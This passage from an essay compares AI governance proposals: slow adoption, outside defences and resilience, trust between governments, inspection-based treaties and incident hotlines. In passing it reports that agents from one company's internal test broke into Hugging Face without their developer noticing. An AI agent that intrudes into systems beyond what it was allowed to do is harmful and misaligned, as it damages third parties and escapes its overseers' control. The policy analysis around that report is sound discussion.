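Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the other proposals misjudge how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, which leaves time to find and repair failures.

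People who do not trust containment would put many defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch a suspicious message whoever wrote it. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and everyone would depend on those few companies never failing.

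The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. Agents' rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index are hard to reconcile with slow change. But the index measures how well agents can do freelance work, and the forecast was mainly about how quickly people would start using agents.

Slow adoption offers little protection inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it. If METR is right about Anthropic, such use is already speeding up progress. Slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face either, because the agents that broke in came from another company's internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission given Maven's part in the war with Iran.

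Their case for ordinary defences has held up better. Constantin reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. On 30 November the company also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to VandeHei and Allen, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Specialists learned of the weakness while they still had time to repair it, which is how resilience is supposed to work.

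It worked because the company that found the weakness reported it. A criminal group or a hostile government would have kept quiet, and a careless developer might not have noticed what its models had found. Resilience therefore depends on monitoring inside the companies and probably on a legal duty to report.

Scher and colleagues object that even if defenders can eventually secure every important computer system, AI may be able to attack before they finish. Other threats, perhaps including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. The ability to recover is no use against a harm that kills most people.

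People have been able to recover from most AI failures so far, so resilience deserves much of the effort whichever other proposals win support. The disagreement is about a rare failure too large to recover from, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too speculative to justify drastic restrictions.

### Build trust between people first

Harari's remedy is political. He signed the October 2025 statement, and Hardin quotes him calling superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools could deliver the benefits more safely. He wants people to learn to trust one another first, which would remove one of the main reasons developers race.

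Building trust first may take too long, because trust between rival governments usually takes decades to build and several of the people quoted here expect dangerous systems within a year or two. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to work without that trust. They expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so the treaty would let each country check the other for itself. Inspections have often made arms control agreements possible between governments that didn't trust each other.

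Harari could fairly reply that a government must trust its rival a little before it lets inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest starting smaller, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and moving to the full treaty in stages. VandeHei and Allen report that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has already called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

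A hotline would give the two governments practice in telling each other about their failures, and a chance to see whether the reports they received were true. But a government can report only what its companies have noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing to Hugging Face.
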